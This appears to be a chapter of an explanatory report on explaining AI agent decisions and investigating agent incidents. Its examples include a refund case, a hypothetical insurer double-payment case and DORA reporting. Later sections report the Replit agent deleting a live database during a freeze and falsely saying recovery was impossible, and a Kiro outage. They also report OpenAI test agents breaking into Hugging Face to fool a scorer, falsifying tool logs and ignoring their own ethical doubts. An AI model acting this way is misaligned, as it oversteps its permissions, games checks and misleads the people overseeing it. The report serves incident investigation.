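> I'm sorry to hear that you are unwell. I checked your booking against our refund policy, which allows refunds only within 24 hours of booking. You contacted us after 30 hours, so I had to refuse your request.

This reply is the most pleasant of the three, but it is also the worst. It misstates the policy, and the log contains no evidence of a careful check. It also argues for only one side and sounds confident, each of which made readers miss more errors in the experiments.

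The agent might instead notice the insurance when it rereads the booking, and would then probably apologise for having overlooked it. The airline can use this answer as a reason to reopen the case, but not as an explanation of the original decision, because the agent would only be guessing that it had overlooked the insurance.

The third reply comes from the policy, the log and the reruns:

> We were wrong to refuse your refund for booking K7Q. An automated system made the decision, and no employee checked it. We refund a ticket if you ask within 24 hours of booking, or at any later time if you have insurance and are ill. The system refused because you asked 30 hours after booking. It should also have considered your insurance and the illness you told us about. When we repeated your request in tests, the system usually made the same mistake unless the message itself mentioned the insurance.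 Please send us a doctor's note. We need nothing else and will pay within seven days of receiving it. If you disagree with any of this, you can reply to this message, and an employee who can change the decision will review your case.

The airline can support every statement in the reply about the decision without relying on the trace. The reruns are its evidence for the word "because".

The airline's managers should keep the paragraph about the tests, even though they may want to delete it because it implies that other insured passengers have wrongly lost refunds. They should also look for those passengers.

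A correct refusal can follow the same pattern. For a passenger without insurance, the airline would give both rules and the facts it used, and could add a sentence such as "This decision is wrong if you asked within 24 hours, or if you had insurance and were ill." That gives her a short version of the argument against the decision, which seemed to help readers in Palod and colleagues' experiment. We don't know whether it helps customers, but the airline could test this by showing volunteers both right and wrong refusals in each style, then comparing the share of wrong ones they contest with the share of right ones they contest.

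### Notes for staff

An employee who takes over the case needs much the same facts, without the apology:

> A passenger says she is ill and wants a refund for booking K7Q. The agent looked up the booking and refused at 14:02:18, and we have paid nothing. Policy version 7 allows a refund within 24 hours of booking, or at any time for an insured passenger who is ill. She asked 30 hours after booking, and the booking record shows insurance. Nobody has asked her for a doctor's note. The agent's stated reason was that the 24-hour window had passed, but we have not tested this explanation.

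The agent's reason is labeled and comes last, so that the employee can compare the facts with the rules before reading it. This order is a precaution that none of these experiments tested. A link to the full trace can follow.

For approvals, Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the original restriction, showing the exact action, stating its combined effect and linking each claim to the log. Suppose an agent handling another passenger's refund wants to pay €620, which is above its limit of €500:

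> The policy reads: "Refunds go only to the card that paid for the booking." The agent has proposed paying €620 to the card ending 4417. It added this card to the booking at 09:14:20, after a message from the passenger. The card ending 2093 paid for the ticket. These details are in log entries 3 and 5. The log does not show who owns the card ending 4417.

A note containing only "Approve refund of €620 for an eligible passenger?" would be accurate, and most people would click yes. With the longer note, the employee will almost certainly notice that the payment is a violation, even though it isn't labeled as one. If the agent changes the amount or the card after she approves, the software should require her approval again.

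The third paragraph of the note appears only if the airline's software connects the new card with the payment. Hossain and colleagues' software detected 89.2% of 120 violations and missed about 13. Even when reviewers were shown the right sentence, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the same number as with the ordinary log. For a rule this simple, the airline should not rely on anyone reading a note, because its payment system can compare the two card numbers and block the refund if they differ.

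## Explaining a serious failure in critical operations

A wrongly refused refund affects one passenger, and the airline can take a week to explain it. When agents bring down a live system or send out large sums by mistake, the firm may have thousands of runs to examine and a regulator expecting a first report within a day.

Suppose an insurer pays claims with three AI agents. The first reads a claim's payment history and writes a note about it, the second approves or rejects a payment, and the third sends the money. One night the payment system is slow and returns "timed out, status unknown" for many requests. By morning the insurer has paid 1,900 claims twice.

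### The order of work

The insurer should first withdraw the agents' permission to make payments, without deleting or restarting anything that may hold unsaved records. It should then copy the logs, instructions, permissions and model versions to storage the agents cannot access.

An incident at OpenAI shows how easily a firm can lose evidence at this stage. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed independent account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Five days before the main attack, OpenAI replaced an internal system while dealing with a security problem, and the replacement erased the messages earlier agents had left for each other there.

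The investigators also began with too narrow a selection. OpenAI first gave them about 285 runs, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. A simpler search for every agent that had used the shared message board raised coverage to just over 90%. The insurer should likewise keep every run from that night, including those with correct payments, because it will need them for comparison.

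The timeline comes next and should begin before the first double payment, with the payment system's slowdown and the last change to the agents' instructions or permissions. OpenAI's records gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated those from moments when an agent happened to see the real time. It checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

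With the timeline in place, the insurer can look for causes by asking what would have stopped the second payment. It might find these:

- **Permissions:** the third agent could pay the same claim twice.
- **Approvals:** no employee had to approve a repeat payment.
- **Instructions:** the first agent had to note whether an earlier payment had "succeeded or failed", which left no word for "unknown".
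- **Monitoring:** an alert about repeat payments went to a mailbox that nobody read at night.

The insurer should only then compare the agents' words with the log, because an investigator who reads a plausible reason first may stop looking for others. The third agent's trace might read "the earlier payment failed, so pay now". The log shows that the agent had received a note saying this, so the trace accurately reflects what the agent read. But the log also shows that the payment system never reported a failure, so the note was wrong.

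The insurer should also state how sure it is of each finding. The rerun results here are invented:

| Finding | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer paid 1,900 claims twice | Payment system and bank statements | Certain |
| The third agent had permission to repeat a payment | Saved permissions | Certain |
| The first agent turned "unknown" into "failed" | Tool outputs and notes in 40 runs that staff read | Certain for those 40, likely for the rest |
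| The wrong note led to the second payment | The agents paid again in 47 of 50 reruns with the original note and 3 of 50 with a corrected one | High for similar cases |
| The first agent chose "failed" because its instructions offered no other word | Its reasoning trace | Low until someone reruns the case with clearer instructions |

The insurer cannot answer some questions about the failure. METR's list of questions for investigations of this kind, as The Decoder summarises it, includes which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Only the model's provider can answer the last question.

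### Finding the decisive step among several agents

An investigator can follow a single agent's log from the request to the outcome, but when three agents are involved, each agent's reasoning can look sensible by itself. The second agent read that the earlier payment had failed and approved a new one, and the third read that approval. An investigator who starts from the double payment and reads only the third agent's trace will find a good reason for paying again.

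Several steps may also have an equal claim to be the one that went wrong. The insurer would have paid only once if the first agent had written "unknown", if the second had checked with the payment system, or if the third had done so. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) settles this by definition. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A step *t* by agent *i* is a candidate if:

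*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with agent *i*'s step *t* corrected) = 0

The decisive error is the earliest candidate, which here is the first agent's note. Shah's method, described earlier, looks for the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome, which would probably be the third agent's payment. The earliest step shows where the false information came from, and the latest shows where a simple check could have prevented the harm.

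Finding either by experiment takes many reruns. If the three agents took 200 steps between them, correcting each step in turn and rerunning the case 50 times per correction would take 10,000 reruns. Researchers have therefore tried having a model read the log to find the step.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error, and models then had to find both. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the highest accuracy the researchers reported for the exact step was 14.2%. Another benchmark from 2025, TRAIL, contains 148 logs in which people marked 841 errors. Models had to give both the place and the type of each error, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

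*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) improved accuracy considerably by having a model infer why a step went wrong, propose a correction and predict whether the run would then have succeeded. This method found the right step in 47% of cases from the automatically built systems in Who&When and 29% of cases from the more complex hand-built ones. However, the model predicted the outcome without rerunning the system, so its answer is a hypothesis for someone to test.

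These scores come from 2024 and 2025 models and probably understate what current models can do. METR's work in 2026 gives some idea of the progress, though on a related but easier task. METR asked agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 mostly very long transcripts for the exact action that had produced each of 100 random messages from the shared board, and they succeeded for 93. This task is easier because software can search for a message's text, whereas a decisive error may be a check that no agent made.

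The insurer can use the same technique to trace a false statement back to its source. The third agent's approval came from the second agent, which relied on a note in which the first agent misreported a tool output. Tracing this takes minutes if every message has an identifier. To find an omission, such as the missing duplicate check, the insurer has to compare the log with its payment rules.

### What DORA requires in a root-cause report

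Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU must report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines. A firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report. If the insurer discovers the double payments at 08:00 on Tuesday and classifies the incident as major at 14:00, the first notification is due by 18:00 that day.

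The final report must include:

- the root causes of the incident
- when the firm resolved the incident and dealt with the root causes
- how it resolved the incident
- direct and indirect costs and losses, and any money recovered
- where they apply, information on recurring incidents and information relevant to resolution authorities, which deal with failing financial firms.

The official template on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, lists five broad types of root cause: malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events. More detailed options follow, and a firm can choose several. The firm must also describe the sequence of events and all the underlying reasons and primary factors that contributed to the incident.

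None of the categories mentions AI. The insurer could choose "insufficient monitoring or failure of monitoring and control" for the unread alert and the third agent's permissions, since its subcategories include identity and access management. It could add a third-party failure if a supplier runs the payment system. "Human error" may not fit a mistake by an agent, because its options, such as lack of training or staff, concern people. Logging has its own subcategory, so a firm that cannot reconstruct what its agents did may have to report the missing logs as a cause.

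An account of events covers most of this. The insurer should label any reason that comes only from a trace as a stated reason. A month may be too short to test that reason. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour to take weeks or months, so the insurer needs to mark which findings are still provisional.

### Replit and the agent that confessed

Replit sells a tool with which people build software by giving instructions to an AI agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a freeze on changes. Lemkin asked the agent what had happened and published its answers, which other evidence partly confirms and partly contradicts:

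| The agent's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It had run commands without permission and destroyed live data | Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, and Lemkin said that a file of instructions banned changes without explicit permission |
| It had seen an empty database, "panicked" and assumed the change was safe | The log could show whether a query had returned an empty database, but not whether this led to the deletion |
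| Nobody could restore the data | Lemkin restored it |

Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as admitting that it "made a catastrophic error in judgment". The agent was right about the deletion, but it wrote its explanation afterwards. People often say they "panicked" to explain a rash act, so a model could easily write the same thing whatever had produced the command. To test whether the empty database prompted the deletion, Replit could have rerun the step many times with a full database and counted the deletions.

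The agent's claim about recovery could have done the most harm. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He then found that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually, but on either account the agent was wrong. Analytics India Magazine had meanwhile reported that the deletion was irreversible. A firm that trusted such a claim might rebuild its records by hand or overwrite the copy it needed. It should check the database itself, or ask the people who run it, to find out whether recovery is possible.

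Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. These measures address permissions and recovery, and would be sensible whether or not the agent had "panicked". The freeze should have limited what the agent was able to do, but it was only a written instruction, which the agent could break.

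The press accounts rely on what the agent wrote after the deletion. A reasoning trace from just before the deletion might have shown whether the agent mentioned the freeze, which the list of commands could not show. The agent's later confession added an unconfirmed motive and a false statement about recovery.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an Amazon AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to an account of the report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The Financial Times got its information from four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which adds that AWS never published its internal report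 on the cause.

In a published rebuttal, quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the event as brief and limited to AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon also called the Financial Times's claim of a second AI-related outage "entirely false", as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

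The two accounts of the December interruption could both be true. Kiro could have chosen to delete the environment, and the access controls could have wrongly allowed it to. According to the news aggregator Briefly, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. If so, either correct permissions or a different choice by the agent might have prevented the outage. A DORA-style report could list both causes, whereas "user error, not AI" excludes the agent's choice.

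Amazon also said that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. That is surely possible, but the statement doesn't establish how likely the problem is. To find out, Amazon could give Kiro the same task and permissions many times in a copy of the system, give engineers the same task, and compare how often each deletes the environment.

Amazon knows far more about the event than outsiders do, but it sells both Kiro and the cloud service. The Financial Times relied on anonymous insiders. The logs and permission settings could establish what Kiro did and who allowed it. The reasoning trace, if Amazon kept one, could show whether Kiro had considered a less drastic change or mentioned that the system was live. The phrase "delete and recreate the environment" in the published accounts is weak evidence of Kiro's reasoning, because it might be an employee's description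 rather than Kiro's own wording.

### The agents' motives in the Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents had to break into each test program through one prescribed weakness. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

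According to METR, the agents' messages and reasoning show that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained as instructed. They already had a way to work out the answers, and they hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting the answers. Their false assumption explains much of what they did. With only the log of commands, an investigator could hardly have discovered it and would probably have guessed that the agents were after the answers.

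METR had a model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
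| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned the scorer to about 60 of the 100 agents and solutions or other runs to about 30. METR did not inspect these classifications in detail and considers the two motives hard to separate. The 100 agents joined an attack that others had already begun, so the figures may not describe the agents that started it. The behaviour of one important coordinator offers some independent support. It seemed to lose interest when its searches found no link between Hugging Face and the test programs, although its run ended soon afterwards.

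The reasoning also helped to correct the log. Agents had falsified the records of tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined. In one, the log showed a command printing a different word from the one it should have printed, and the agent stated in its reasoning that the substitution had worked. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An execution log is therefore only as reliable as the barrier between the agents and the software that writes it. METR found no sign that the agents had tried to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning.

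The reasoning could be misleading in other respects. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A monitor that treated expressed concern as a sign of restraint would have been wrong about most of these agents.

The review of the reasoning also introduced errors. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could read only a fraction of the transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to review them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had attached a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change, and the reviewing model's summary did not make the deception clear. OpenAI also limited how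 much raw reasoning METR could publish, so readers see many passages only in paraphrase.

The agents' reasoning explains little of why OpenAI did not stop them earlier, but OpenAI's own account explains more. An internal team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, and concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (training the models to behave as intended) as of security, CyberScoop reports. These organisational causes would belong in a root-cause report even if every agent had described its motives perfectly.

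Nobody has yet published a test of the main motive. OpenAI could give agents the same impossible tasks, truthfully tell half of them that no scorer will read their transcripts, and compare how many in each group look for ways to fool a scorer. But OpenAI has deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and it told METR that OpenAI's own researchers cannot use the model either. OpenAI could still run the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result might not hold for the deactivated model, which did most of the damage.
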